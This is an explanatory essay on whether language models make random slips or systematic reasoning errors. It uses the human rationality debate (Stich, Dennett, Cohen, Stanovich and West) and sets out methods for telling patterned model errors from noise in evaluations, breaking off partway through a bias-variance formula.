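# Whether AI systems are systematically irrational or only make isolated errors

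## What separates an isolated error from systematic irrationality

An isolated error comes from chance or a passing disturbance and does not recur in a pattern. A reasoner is systematically irrational if, under ordinary conditions, it breaks the rules of good reasoning in recurring, predictable ways. Psychologists and philosophers have argued since the 1970s about which of the two explains human mistakes. People who test AI systems now face the same question about language models, the programs that run chatbots such as ChatGPT.

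Suppose someone asks two chatbots a question about medical testing. A disease affects 1 person in 1,000, and the test for it comes out positive for 5% of healthy people. If a person tests positive and nothing else is known about her, how likely is she to have the disease? The right answer is about 2%. If the test misses no real cases, a group of 1,000 people will produce about 50 false positives and 1 true positive, so only about 1 positive result in 51 is correct. One chatbot misplaces a decimal point and answers 20%, but it answers 2% every time the questioner asks again. The other chatbot answers 95% every time, and when the questioner raises the false positive rate to 10%, it answers 90%.

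Humans have also given the 95% answer. In 1978, Casscells and two colleagues put this problem to staff and students at Harvard Medical School, as Samuels and Stich (2004) recount in *Rationality and Psychology*. Of those asked, 45% answered 95%, and only 18% came close to 2%.

A single transcript would not show whether an error was isolated or systematic, yet almost everything a user might do about it depends on which it is. Knowing about the decimal slip tells a user only that the chatbot will sometimes be wrong, while knowing about the 95% habit lets them predict which questions it will get wrong and what answers it will give. Asking five times and taking the most common answer gets rid of the slip. The chatbot with the 95% habit would answer 95% all five times, and the agreement would make the answer look more reliable than it is. That chatbot needs retraining, a calculator, or a user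 who knows not to ask it such questions. A hospital that ran one model on all its test results could tolerate scattered slips, which a second look would mostly catch, but a systematic error would affect every patient of the same type in the same direction.

### Where the distinction comes from

In *Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?* (1985), the philosopher Stephen Stich asked whether experiments could show that people depart from normative standards of rationality "in systematic ways". He was arguing against two other philosophers, Daniel Dennett and L. Jonathan Cohen, whose arguments implied that no experiment could show this.

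One of Stich's examples was the selection task, a puzzle devised by the psychologist Peter Wason. The subject sees four half-masked cards and has to say which masks must come off to settle whether, on these cards, a circle on the left always goes with a circle on the right. In one group of 128 university students, five got it right. Stich's point rests on the other 123, whose mistakes were "not randomly distributed". Four cards allow fifteen different selections, fourteen of them wrong. If the students had merely been inattentive, their answers should have been spread over many of those fourteen. Instead, two wrong answers dominated, even when experimenters changed the wording and details of the puzzle.

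"Episodic failure" and "routine failure" are convenient names for the two kinds of error, but Stich does not use them as a pair in his 1985 paper. The closest he comes is a remark about Bacon, Hume, Freud and D. H. Lawrence, who pictured human life as having only a few scattered episodes of *rational* thought.

Samuels and Stich (2015) point out in *Irrationality* that even the keenest defenders of human reason admit that people think badly when they are tired, drunk or in a rage. Findings limited to such cases would not have been controversial. But in the early 1970s, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman began to report failures in people who were sober, rested and calm, on a broad range of problems.

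### Standards, competence and performance

To call an answer an error at all, one needs a normative standard: a rule that says how one ought to reason or choose. Researchers in this field seldom state theirs. According to Samuels, Stich and Faucher (1999), in *Reason and Rationality*, most of them tacitly rely on what the philosopher Edward Stein calls the Standard Picture, on which the rules come from logic, probability theory and decision theory. One such rule says that two things together can never be more probable than either of them alone:

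P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

For the disease test the standard is Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of illness after a positive result as

P(ill | positive) = (0.001 × 1) / (0.001 × 1 + 0.999 × 0.05) ≈ 0.02

A person who answers 95% has left out the disease's low prevalence of 0.001. Psychologists call this base-rate neglect. It is a cognitive bias, meaning a patterned departure from a normative standard in judgement or choice.

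The distinction between competence and performance comes from linguistics. Noam Chomsky proposed that every speaker has an internal grammar, a set of rules that determines which sentences belong to the language. Those rules are the speaker's competence. Performance is what the speaker actually says and judges, which also depends on memory, attention, motivation and other factors. A performance error occurs when one of these factors leads the speaker to produce something the rules do not allow. In reasoning, competence is the set of inference rules a reasoner has, and a performance error is a slip in applying them. In *Is Man a Rational Animal?*, Stich uses this distinction to interpret Aristotle's claim that humans are rational animals as meaning that normal people have rational rules, even if they often fail to follow them. On this reading, the irrational behavior of people who are drunk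 or angry does not refute the claim.

Samuels and colleagues point out a difference between grammar and reasoning. We can sensibly ask whether one person's rules of reasoning are better than another's, but not whether a French speaker's or a Chinese speaker's rules of grammar are the correct ones. A competence for reasoning can therefore be faulty, and a reasoner who follows faulty rules perfectly will still make mistakes, which Samuels and colleagues call competence errors. On the most pessimistic reading of the experiments, people make these errors systematically.

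### Three questions inside the word "systematic"

Discussions of systematic error tend to conflate three questions that can have different answers: whether the error recurs, whether it leans one way, so that the wrong answers resemble one another, and whether it comes from a rule that the reasoner holds. An experimenter can settle the first two by counting answers, but has to infer whether there is a rule because nobody can observe it directly.

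Suppose a person multiplies six-digit numbers in his head and gets nearly every answer wrong. If his answers are sometimes too high and sometimes too low, with no consistent direction, there is no reason to suspect that he misunderstands multiplication.

An error can also recur in the same direction without coming from a faulty rule. Samuels and colleagues give the sentence "What what what he wanted cost would buy in Germany was amazing." Most English speakers consistently reject it. Their internal grammar may well allow it, since its clauses are legitimately nested, but short-term memory cannot keep track of them. Tversky and Kahneman found a similar pattern in arithmetic when they gave people five seconds to estimate 8×7×6×5×4×3×2×1, and gave others the same product in ascending order. The median estimates were 2,250 and 512, respectively. Both were far below the correct answer, 40,320,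 but the time limit accounts for much of the error. Performance errors are therefore not necessarily isolated, because a limit on memory or time can produce mistakes as regular as those from any faulty rule.

An error that looks isolated can also be systematic. A headteacher calculates her school's average mark by averaging the class averages, which gives the right figure as long as the classes are the same size. One year a class shrinks by half and she gets the figure wrong. The records show a single error, but it comes from the rule she has used all along.

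In some cases, the answer to all three questions may be yes. Tversky and Kahneman showed people personality profiles. When a man seemed unlikely to be a lawyer but likely to be a Republican, people rated him moderately likely to be a Republican lawyer, and so more likely to be a Republican lawyer than a lawyer. According to the explanation Stich reports, people compare the profile with each stereotype and average the two results. For example, a man who scores 10% for "lawyer" and 70% for "Republican" gets 40% for both together. Averaging would produce this error whenever the two scores differ, and that regularity is the evidence that people are following a rule.

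Systematic irrationality, as defined at the start, requires only that the error recur predictably under ordinary conditions. The claim that a rule lies behind the error goes further and is harder to defend. Samuels and Stich set out the debate about human rationality as a series of increasingly strong claims. The mildest is that people's judgements regularly deviate from the norms of rationality on many problems. A bolder claim adds that rules of thumb explain many of these deviations. The boldest, which Samuels and Stich find the least plausible, is that untutored people have nothing better than such rules of thumb to reason with. Evidence that an error recurs supports the mildest claim but does little to support the boldest.

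Some evidence suggests that not all reasoning mistakes are slips. Hitchcock (2000) describes a study in which the psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West gave the same people four kinds of reasoning test. If the mistakes were random, a person's score on one test would not predict their score on another. The scores correlated, modestly but well beyond chance, for every pair of tests except statistical reasoning and argument evaluation. Stanovich and West concluded that not all the mistakes were random performance errors. The result is stronger evidence against pure chance than for faulty rules, because a habitually careless person would also do badly on all four tests.

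### Failures that are not irrational

Some recurring failures are not signs of irrationality. Critics of experiments on human reasoning have argued this for decades, and Stanovich has collected their alternative explanations: the subjects made a momentary mistake, the task exceeded human capacity, the experimenter applied the wrong standard, or the subjects understood the question differently from the experimenter.

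Ignorance of facts is the simplest case. A chatbot that names last year's champion because its training text stops there lacks a fact, but it may reason well from the facts it has. The disease problem rules out this excuse because the question includes all the numbers. Ignorance of the *rules* is harder to classify. Someone who has never learned Bayes' rule lacks knowledge, but lacking the right rules is also what the pessimists mean by a defective competence. Education does not remove the problem either. In the pessimists' view, as *Rethinking Rationality* (Samuels, Stich and Tremoulet, 2012) describes it, some people master the correct procedures, but even they often fail to use them without special effort. In a well-known experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, 89% of statistically naive subjects judged a woman called Linda more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, as did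 85% of graduate students in decision science at Stanford.

Lack of ability is also different from irrationality. Nobody calls a person irrational for failing to multiply eight numbers in five seconds. In people, at least, ability and rationality are fairly separable. The British Psychological Society's *What intelligence tests miss* reports a correlation of roughly 0.20 to 0.35 between intelligence and performance on a range of probabilistic and scientific reasoning tasks, so many clever people do poorly on them.

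The last case is competent pursuit of a goal that the observer does not share or want. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other rejects the split, both get nothing. Recipients frequently refuse offers below a quarter of the total, which looks foolish if they only want money. If they also care about fairness, as Samuels and Stich report some evolutionary psychologists arguing, refusing may be a sensible way to get what they want. Similarly, a chatbot that a shop has tuned to sell extended warranties might recommend one to every customer. Its advice is predictably bad for customers, but the fault lies in the goal the shop gave it, and better reasoning would only make it more effective at selling warranties.

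### Why a language model's answers vary

A language model is a very large mathematical function fitted to text. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. Software then draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Developers usually train the model further on good answers and people's ratings to turn it into a chatbot, which still writes one token at a time.

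Random draws are the main reason why one model gives different answers to the same question. Suppose that when the model reaches the figure for the disease test, it gives a probability of 70% to "2", 20% to "95" and 10% to various other numbers. About seven in ten people who ask will get the right answer, "2". An early draw can matter more than a late one. For example, "95" becomes likely if the working happens to open with the accuracy of the test, while "2" becomes likely if it opens with a group of 1,000 people.

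A setting called temperature controls how strongly sampling favours the most likely tokens. At zero, the software always takes the top token, so the answers are nearly identical across runs, with any variation coming from how the hardware rounds and groups its calculations. This can make a nearly even choice look like a consistent tendency. If "2" and "95" were almost equally likely, the model would still give the same one on every run.

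A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought before it answers, often through rewards for correct solutions to problems with checkable answers. The chain gives the model a chance to catch a mistake, such as a misplaced decimal point, partway through. It also consists of thousands of randomly sampled tokens, so two runs on the same problem can reason quite differently, and an early mistake can carry through to the end.

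A model has no counterpart to fatigue, drink or rage, so the usual human signs of an isolated error are missing. Randomness in the draws is an imperfect substitute. In the example above, each "95" is drawn at random, and a user who saw only one would reasonably call it a slip. Over a thousand runs, though, "95" would appear about 200 times and all other wrong numbers combined about 100 times. The model usually answers correctly, but most of its errors are the same one.

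## The dispute over whether human reasoning is systematically irrational

Stich's 1985 paper first describes experiments in which ordinary people break the rules of logic and probability in regular ways. It then challenges three philosophical arguments that no experiment could show people to be systematically irrational. If any one of these arguments were sound, psychologists would have to explain such results in some other way, however often they recurred.

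### The experiments

In one version of Wason's selection task, four cards lie on a table, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible sides are E, C, 5 and 4. The task is to decide which cards you must turn over to find out whether the claim "If a card has a vowel on one side, it has an odd number on the other" is true.

Only a card with a vowel and an even number can make the claim false. The E could have an even number on its back, and the 4 could have a vowel, so those are the cards to turn. The C doesn't matter because the claim is only about vowels. The 5 doesn't matter because no letter on its back could make the claim false.

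Stich reports that most people choose the E and many also choose the 5, but a large majority don't choose the 4. They miss an inference called modus tollens: if P implies Q, and Q is false, then P is false. According to Rysiew (2008), in *Rationality Disputes*, they seem to show confirmation bias, a preference for evidence that would support a claim over evidence that could refute it. Stich's 128 students saw circles instead of letters, but their two most common wrong answers were equivalent to "E and 5" and "E alone".

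Wason and his colleague Philip Johnson-Laird also showed people their mistakes. A subject who had asked to see only the equivalent of the E would then uncover the equivalent of the 4 and find that it broke the rule. Many agreed that this card made the rule false but still insisted that they had not needed to see it. Inattention is a poor explanation, since the card was in front of them.

Changing the subject matter can nearly eliminate the error. One experiment replaced the cards with envelopes and used the rule "if it is sealed, then it has a 5d stamp on it" (5d was five pence in old British money). The logic was the same, so the correct answer was to check the sealed envelope and the one with a different stamp, and 22 of 24 people got it right. They could evidently see why a counterexample matters, so the failure with letters doesn't show a complete inability to reason this way. But someone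 who can apply modus tollens to stamps and not to vowels is not simply following a rule of logic, because the rule applies equally to both.

The envelope result comes from a small group, and Stich cites in a footnote a paper by Griggs and Cox whose title calls the effect "elusive". Experimenters have since tried many other versions. Samuels and colleagues find the results bewildering, because no obvious feature separates the easy versions from the hard ones. Some evolutionary psychologists think people do well on versions that involve an exchange of favours, because reasoning about such exchanges would have mattered to their ancestors.

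Stich's second example is the conjunction fallacy, which is judging two things together to be more probable than one of them alone, as people did with the Republican lawyer. In December 1980, the month after Ronald Reagan won the presidency, Tversky and Kahneman asked 93 people with no statistical training to rank how likely he was to do four things in 1981. Of the 93 people, 68% thought he was more likely to support unwed mothers *and* cut aid to local governments than to support unwed mothers. Cutting aid presumably sounded like Reagan, so adding it made an unlikely policy sound more like him.

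The same mistake could distort judgements about safety. Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein found that people rate a sequence of events as more probable than the least likely event in it. Suppose a reactor accident requires three independent failures, each with a probability of 1 in 10. The probability of all three is 1 in 1,000, but someone who made this mistake would put it above 1 in 10.

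The third example is belief perseverance, which means keeping a belief after losing the evidence for it. Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and a colleague asked people to tell real suicide notes from fake ones. As the subjects worked, the experimenters gave them false feedback, telling some that they were doing much better than average, some that they were about average and some that they were doing much worse. The experimenters then explained the deception and showed each subject the instruction sheet that had assigned them to a group. On a later questionnaire, the "success" group still rated their performance and ability much higher than the average group did, and the "failure" group rated theirs lower.

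Researchers have replicated all three effects. Stich reports that belief perseverance, like the errors on the selection task, appears in many variations of the experiment, including some outside the laboratory. Nearly two decades later, Samuels and Stich found that researchers had repeatedly reproduced the conjunction fallacy and overconfidence. On hard questions, people who say they are 100% sure are right only about 80% of the time, and neither warnings nor offers of money or champagne make a significant difference. Students, physicians and CIA analysts are all overconfident in this way. The evidence for these effects comes from many separate studies, which is weaker than evidence from a single large study with a plan fixed in advance, because journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect. The least secure finding is that realistic material improves performance on the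 selection task.

### Dennett's argument from belief

Dennett's first argument starts from what it takes to have beliefs. He holds that when we explain someone's actions by their beliefs and desires, we treat them as an *intentional system*. Such a system has the beliefs it ought to have, given its senses, needs and history, and acts as a rational agent with those beliefs would.

Dennett argues that there is no coherent way to describe the beliefs of a woman who insists both that a shop is open and that it is closed. If we assume that she is rational, we have to conclude that she does not mean what she says. If we take her at her word, we credit her with beliefs no rational system would have, and so give up the assumption of rationality that let us talk about her beliefs in the first place.

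Dennett claims only that people must be rational if they have beliefs, but even this would rule out the psychologists' conclusion that people systematically reason badly. Inferring means forming new beliefs from old ones. On his view, a creature that systematically broke the rules of inference would have no beliefs, so it could not infer at all, and no experimenter could truthfully report that it inferred badly.

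Stich responds by pointing to people who failed the selection task. Some of them chose the wrong pair of cards and vigorously defended their belief that they had to see those two. They understood what the experimenter was asking. This description is coherent, even though it says they reached a belief by bad reasoning.

Dennett's view has one fact in its favour, which he attributes to the philosopher W. V. Quine. A blatant contradiction is the best evidence that we have misunderstood someone. Stich accepts this but explains it differently. He proposes that when we ascribe beliefs to people, we assume that they resemble us in relevant ways, rather than that they are fully rational. Most of us can imagine overlooking the 4, so we readily say that someone believes the 4 is irrelevant. But we can't imagine thinking that a shop is both open and closed, so when someone says it is, we look for another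 interpretation, such as that the staff are inside but have stopped serving.

Both theories explain the shop case, but only Stich's explains the selection task, which is a good reason to prefer it, though he admits that it needs much more detail. Rysiew reaches a similar conclusion with a shorter argument. Perhaps we can ascribe beliefs only to someone who respects some rules of inference, but it does not follow that they must respect all or even most of them. At most, Dennett's argument rules out a completely irrational believer, and the experiments had not found one.

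Stich's theory also has an awkward consequence. If ascribing beliefs to a creature depends on how much it resembles us, it would be hard to describe a creature as believing anything if its mistakes were regular but utterly foreign to us.

### The argument from natural selection

Dennett's second argument appeals to evolution. He only hints at it, so Stich reconstructs it from two premises. The first is that natural selection favours ways of reasoning that generally produce true beliefs, because animals with true beliefs cope better with their surroundings. The second is that such ways of reasoning are rational. If both are true, millions of years of selection must have made people rational. The philosopher Jerry Fodor claimed, in a line that Rysiew quotes, that organisms "either know the elements of logic or become posthumous".

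Stich disputes the first premise by describing John Garcia's experiments on rats. Garcia's group gave rats distinctively flavoured food or water, then enough radiation to make them ill. After a single episode, the rats strongly avoided that flavour. Other laboratories found the same effect even when the radiation came 12 hours after the meal. The rats did not learn to avoid the cage they had eaten in, or pellets of a distinctive size.

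The rats behaved as if they believed that the flavour had made them ill. This was false in the laboratory, and Stich suspects that such a belief would usually be false in the wild too, since many illnesses probably come from germs that do not travel in food. He has no figures for this, but his argument requires only that a biologist would not be puzzled if he were right. If bad food causes two of a rat's ten illnesses, a rat that blames an unusual meal every time will be wrong eight times, but it will lose only eight harmless foods. If it waited for better evidence, it might eat the poison again and die.

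One could object that an aversion to a flavour is not a belief. Stich replies that selection could shape beliefs in the same way, by favouring a habit of inference that is usually wrong but right when it matters most.

He uses the example of a toad to argue against the second premise. The toad can learn in one attempt to avoid a noxious species of millipede, but it will keep swallowing BBs (small metal pellets for air guns) for as long as someone rolls them past, eventually becoming so full that it would struggle to leap away from danger. Its rule is roughly that small moving things are food unless they have tasted bad, which works well in environments without rolling BBs.

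Stich admits that nobody really knows what counts as rational for a toad, so he turns to people. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Lee Ross argue that people expect causes to resemble their effects. They cite a belief among the Azande of central Africa that ringworm can be cured with fowl droppings, which look like it. Nisbett and Ross think the same habit is central to psychoanalysis and to everyday explanations of disease and crime. This habit may have served hunter-gatherers well, but Stich considers it plainly out of place in modern research into the causes of cancer.

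The rat example is stronger because it does not depend on deciding what is rational for an animal. A defender of the second premise could claim only that a way of reasoning is rational in the setting where it evolved. Stich is unsure about that, but even if it were true, it would not help someone work out what a positive medical test means, since our prehistoric ancestors never had to do this.

Dennett could also try to save the argument by defining rational reasoning as whatever selection favours. Stich thinks this doesn't answer the psychologists, who claim that people break the rules of logic and probability, not that their habits have no evolutionary history.

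Rysiew finds a further gap in the evolutionary argument, since natural selection could favour reliable thinking that does not use the rules of logic. People may reach mostly true beliefs by processes that involve no general rules, so a species could thrive even if most of its members failed the selection task. Some critics, including the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, go further and object to using the rules of logic as the standard for rationality.

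### Cohen's argument from intuition

L. Jonathan Cohen accepts that people reason badly but denies that their competence could be at fault. In *Can Human Irrationality Be Experimentally Demonstrated?* (1981), he wrote that the experimental study of human rationality had become entangled in "a web of paradox" over the previous decade or so. He begins by arguing that normative standards come from intuitions, meaning people's untutored judgements about which particular inferences are acceptable.

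The philosopher Nelson Goodman devised the method for getting from intuitions to rules. We look for rules that fit our judgements about particular inferences. We change a rule if it permits an inference we cannot accept, and we reject an inference if it breaks a rule we are unwilling to change. Philosophers call the agreement eventually reached between rules and judgements *reflective equilibrium*.

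Cohen argues that psychologists have to describe human reasoning competence by finding the simplest set of rules that accounts for most of people's intuitions, which is also how the normative standard is set. Because the data and the method are the same, the rules will be the same, so people's competence has to match the standard. If psychologists did find a different competence, the intuitions it produced would be a reason to revise the standard. Cohen can accept that people make many mistakes, but he counts every one as a performance error, like a slip of the tongue.

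Stich objects that this works only if everyone has the same competence. English and Korean speakers have different grammars, and an Oxford don's grammar differs, to a smaller extent, from a Shetland crofter's. If rules of reasoning also vary, Cohen's method will produce several sets of norms, and Cohen needs to say which is correct. He could say that each person's rules are right for that person, but then no inference could be stupid if it followed the reasoner's own rules.

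Majority opinion is a poor test of good reasoning, because most people probably overlook regression to the mean, the tendency for a more ordinary result to follow an extreme one. A pupil who comes top in one test will usually do a little worse in the next, even if they work just as hard. A parent who blames the drop on laziness is reasoning badly, even if most other parents would do the same.

Stich's own view, developed with Nisbett, is that we criticise an inference by comparing it with the principles that experts in that kind of reasoning accept on reflection. Many educated people find regression to the mean counter-intuitive, for example, but come to distrust that intuition when they learn that statisticians accept the principle. On this view, it is no more paradoxical for most people to have a faulty competence in probability than in physics. Stich also finds the view hopeful, because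 education can improve an acquired competence, whereas people would be stuck with an innate one.

His evidence that competences differ is the weakest part of his reply. He relies mostly on the experiments themselves, which Cohen would say reveal only differences in performance. An experiment that Samuels and colleagues describe shows how hard this is to settle. Kahneman and Tversky told some people that a group consisted of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and told others the reverse. They then asked how likely a randomly chosen member was to be an engineer. With no other information, people gave correct median answers of 30% and 70%. They also read a description of a man called Dick that contained nothing relevant to his job. The correct answers were still 30% and 70%, but both groups gave a median of 50%.

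Cohen could say that these people knew the rule but the description distracted them. Nisbett and Ross conclude that if useless information could distract these people from the rule, their grasp of it must have been very weak. Both accounts predict the same answers, so the answers can't show which account is right.

The appeal to experts has difficulties too. As the Linda problem showed, training does not reliably prevent the conjunction fallacy. Stich can reply that experts set the norm by what they accept on reflection, not by their first reactions. But where statisticians still disagree after reflection, his account does not supply a single norm. An account that left out experts, however, would have to count some obvious mistakes as justified. Rysiew's example is the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a fair coin is more likely to come up heads after five tails in a row. He thinks this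 belief is probably in reflective equilibrium for most people.

Rysiew reports a consensus that none of the three arguments clearly establishes a limit on how irrational people could be. That leaves the question to experiment, but an experimenter still has to rule out performance errors to show that people's competence is flawed.

### Whether poor reasoning makes people irrational

A better reply to Stich accepts the experimental results but disputes his use of the word "irrational". *Predictably Irrational?*, a book chapter that answers him by name, uses the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's account of irrationality, in which people are irrational when their attitudes conflict with their own judgement. For example, someone who fears a spider in the bath despite knowing that it is harmless is irrational.

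Someone who gets a sum wrong can be criticized for it, but they aren't irrational if they believe what they think they have good reason to believe. Suppose a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Someone who says the ball costs 10 cents is wrong, because it costs 5 cents, but they think they have good reason to believe their answer.

The chapter treats belief perseverance in the same way. A student named Karen decides from her test results that she has a talent for science. She later learns that the results were wrong but keeps the belief, because she no longer remembers that they were her only evidence for it. She has made a mistake, but her belief does not conflict with her own judgement.

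This explanation fits Karen better than it fits the people who sorted suicide notes. The experimenters had told them in detail that the feedback was false before they filled in the questionnaire, so they would have needed some other reason to think they were good or bad at the task, such as how easy it had felt. The people who agreed that a card broke Wason's rule, but denied that they had needed to see it, are even harder to explain this way. They seem to have gone against their own judgement, which would make them irrational even in Scanlon's narrow sense.

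The chapter also distinguishes irrational attitudes from irrational people. For Scanlon, a rational being is one that can recognise, assess and respond to reasons, and a person can have this capacity while often reasoning badly. To show that people lack this capacity, Stich would need evidence of a much more general failure than his experiments provide. Kahneman disliked the claim that his work with Tversky showed people are irrational. He said it showed only that economists' model of a rational agent describes people poorly.

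Ernest Sosa objects to the standard by which people are judged irrational. In *Are Humans Rational?* (1999), he describes the charge as one of systematic mistakes, including the misapplication of elementary rules of logic. In *Man The Rational Animal?*, Sosa and Galloway (2000) argue that a close look at the experimental results casts doubt on the reasoning behind such conclusions. They deny that being rational just means obeying the rules of logic and probability, and compare rationality with tallness. We call a man tall by comparison with other people, so it would be odd to say that people in general are short. If "rational" similarly means rational by ordinary human standards, people in general cannot fall below the standard.

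Psychologists can count how often people break the conjunction rule, and predict when they will, without deciding whether people are irrational, just as anyone can measure a man's height without deciding whether he is tall. Sosa and Galloway's argument therefore counts more against the general claim that humans are irrational than against the claim that people regularly depart from particular normative standards.

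Stich's later work moves closer to his critics. In *Is Man a Rational Animal?* he concludes that the research proves neither Aristotle nor his opponents right, because the question in the title is too simple. He and Samuels defend a "middle way", on which people reason worse than the most optimistic evolutionary psychologists suggest but better than the harshest readings of the experiments imply. They find some support in dual-processing theories, which hold that quick, automatic thinking works alongside slower thinking that can follow formal rules.

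### Stanovich and West's test

Stanovich and West (2000), in *Individual differences in reasoning*, approached the dispute through the differences between people. Stanovich (1999) points out that some people give the right answer even on problems that most people get wrong, so the gap that needs explaining is between the normative standard and the *typical* answer. For example, five of Stich's 128 students solved the selection task. Finding out who gets a problem right can help explain why others do not.

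The four explanations that Stanovich collected from critics are easier to compare on a single case. Suppose a student faces the cards E, C, 5 and 4 and chooses E and 5. She may have made a slip, and would have chosen the 4 if she had been paying attention. She may lack the working memory to think through what could be on the back of each card. The experimenter may be applying the wrong standard, if choosing E and 5 is a sensible way to gather evidence in ordinary life. Or she may have understood the question differently, for instance by taking "if" to mean "if and only if". But that misreading would not explain her answer, because it would require turning over all four cards.

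These explanations lead to different expectations about who will do well. If the task exceeds many people's capacity, those with more general ability should do better on it. Some evidence supports this. The British Psychological Society's article reports modest correlations with intelligence, and *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence* (Burgoyne et al., 2021) notes that scores on rationality tests rise with fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. But if the experimenter has the wrong standard, there is no obvious reason for the ablest people to be the ones who meet it.

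Stanovich and West found correlations between scores on four tests, which covered syllogisms, the selection task, statistical reasoning and the evaluation of arguments. These correlations bear on the first explanation, because random slips would not produce them. If everyone knew all the rules but slipped on one question in five purely by chance, a person who scored badly on syllogisms would just have been unlucky, and that score could not predict how they did on the selection task.

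According to Hitchcock, the correlations for five of the six pairs of tests were significant at the 0.001 level, which means that correlations so large would appear less than once in a thousand times if the scores were unrelated. It does not mean that the correlations were large. A correlation of 0.3, for example, would mean that differences on one test account for only 9% of the variation on the other (0.3² = 0.09). The other 91% need not be chance, because the tests may call on different skills, so the correlations cannot be used to estimate how many mistakes were slips.

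The result counts against the idea that everyone has sound rules and is equally prone to random slips. Cohen could still attribute the correlations to habitual carelessness or poor memory in some people whose competence is sound.

A correlation of zero would not have shown that the mistakes were slips either. If everyone followed the same faulty rule on one of the tests, everyone would get the same score on it, and there would be no variation to correlate even though the mistake was systematic. Stich's selection task comes close to this, since 123 of the 128 students got it wrong.

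Myside bias is the tendency to favour one's own side of an argument. In a study that Stanovich et al. (2013) describe, people tended to give more arguments for their own position than against it, but the strength of this tendency did not correlate with cognitive ability. Looking only for a correlation with ability would therefore have missed a consistent bias in the answers.

A total score also doesn't show which mistakes people made. A student who chooses E and 5 gets the same mark as one who chooses C and 4, although only the first has made the common mistake. To find such a pattern, an experimenter has to look at the wrong answers. Even if those answers consistently lean one way, the cause need not be a faulty rule, since random noise in people's judgements can sometimes produce a consistent lean.

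## How to tell random errors from patterned ones in an evaluation

A person who attempts the same puzzle repeatedly remembers the earlier attempts, so Stanovich and West looked for patterns across people and tests instead of across one person's repeated answers. A language model keeps no memory of previous conversations unless the software supplies one, so an evaluator can resample it by asking the same question many times to see how the answers vary. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, points out that experimenters outside computing can rarely measure this kind of noise directly.

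Resampling alone reveals little about why a model makes an error. A model that gives the same wrong answer a hundred times might have a faulty way of reasoning, or it might be misreading one ambiguous word each time. To find out which, an evaluator has to change one thing at a time.

### Testing for a suspected pattern

Before the test, the evaluator needs to write down the wrong answer that the hypothesis predicts, called the lure. In the disease problem, a model that neglects the base rate should subtract the false positive rate from 100% and answer 95%. The lure has to be recorded in advance because someone who searches through wrong answers afterwards can nearly always find a pattern in them.

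Next comes resampling. If the model answers 95% in 98 runs out of 100, the random draws cannot be what is producing the error.

The evaluator then rewrites the question without changing the problem. The false positive rate can come before the prevalence, "illness" can replace "disease", and in a multiple-choice version the 95% can move from option A to option D. Otherwise, a model that favours option A when unsure would seem to fall for any tempting wrong answer placed there. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) cites other researchers' finding that minor reordering of the answer choices moved models by up to eight places in the rankings on MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge.

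Altering a question can accidentally change its right answer, so the altered versions need checking. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) did this for *Brittlebench*, a test of how models cope with typos, stray characters and paraphrases. They had a language model examine 100 samples of each kind of change on each set of questions. Three human experts also labelled samples of the riskiest kinds, such as deleted words, and found that the question still contained everything needed to answer it in 99.8% of the cases they judged.

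A model may have read a famous puzzle and its solution in training, and may recognise the puzzle even when it is reworded. The evaluator therefore writes new items with the same structure. Suppose 1 part in 500 from a factory is cracked, and a scanner catches every cracked part but also flags 8% of the sound ones. A flagged part has about a 2.4% chance of being cracked, but a model that neglects the base rate would answer 92%. If the model's wrong answers move from 95% on the original puzzle to 92% on this one, it has not simply memorised a number.

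Control items remove the feature that prompts the error but keep the rest of the problem. One control gives the counts directly: of 1,000 people, 1 is ill and tests positive, and 50 are healthy and test positive. What share of the positives are ill? A model that also fails this item probably has trouble with division or with the word "share". A second control raises the prevalence to one half. Among 1,000 people, there are then 500 true positives and 25 false ones, so the right answer is 500/525, or about 95%, which is also what the faulty rule gives. A model that neglects base rates should do well on this item and badly on the original, while a careless model should do about equally badly on both.

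Finally, the evaluator counts how many of the wrong answers are the lure. With four options, three are wrong, so random errors would land on the lure a third of the time. If a model got 60 items wrong, about 20 of its answers should be the lure, give or take 4. A count of 45 would be very unlikely to arise by chance. An even split is only a rough baseline because some wrong options are less plausible than others, so it is better to compare the lure's share with how often the model picks the same option on the control items.

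Jones and Steinhardt (2022), in *Capturing Failures of Large Language Models via Human Cognitive Biases*, used a design of this kind on Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing computer code. Before each of 164 programming problems, they placed an unrelated function that ended in a useless line such as "return False". They predicted that Codex would do worse and would copy the useless line. Its success rate fell from 32.9% to between 2.4% and 10.6%, depending on the line. The line appeared word for word in 81% of its programs, compared with 4.5% when nothing came before the problem.

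Codex's copying from the prompt is more informative than its drop in accuracy, which alone would show only that clutter makes the task harder, not how. Someone could still object that Codex read the prompt differently from the experimenters, since a programmer who opened a file of unfinished functions might assume that the next one should be unfinished too. Jones and Steinhardt partly answer this objection by noting that Codex often wrote "return False" even when the problem stated that the function must return another type of value.

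In a companion experiment, Jones and Steinhardt put a half-correct solution before the problem, made up of the opening lines of a real solution and a loop that printed the variables. When the prompt also included at least one line of the real solution, Codex used the loop in 32% to 61% of its programs. Renaming the half-correct function made almost no difference, and many of the affected programs were not plain copies, so neither the name nor simple copying explains the result. But Jones and Steinhardt took only one answer per prompt, always choosing the most likely token. They found a pattern because the error recurred across many problems, but they did not measure how much Codex's answers would have varied on any one problem.

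### Dividing error into statistical bias and variance

Sometimes an evaluator has no particular lure in mind and wants to know how much of a model's error is consistent. Statisticians have a formula for this:

error = statistical bias² + variance

Statistical bias is the part of the error that remains when one averages the model's answers to the same question. Variance is the part that comes from its answers differing from one run to the next. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, use the formula to define a third quantity:

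error-incoherence = variance / error

It runs from 0, when the model makes the same error every time, to 1, when its errors have no consistent part.

The arithmetic is simplest with right and wrong answers. Score a right answer 1 and a wrong answer 0, so that a perfect model would always score 1. If a model answers a question correctly with probability p, its average score on that question is p, and

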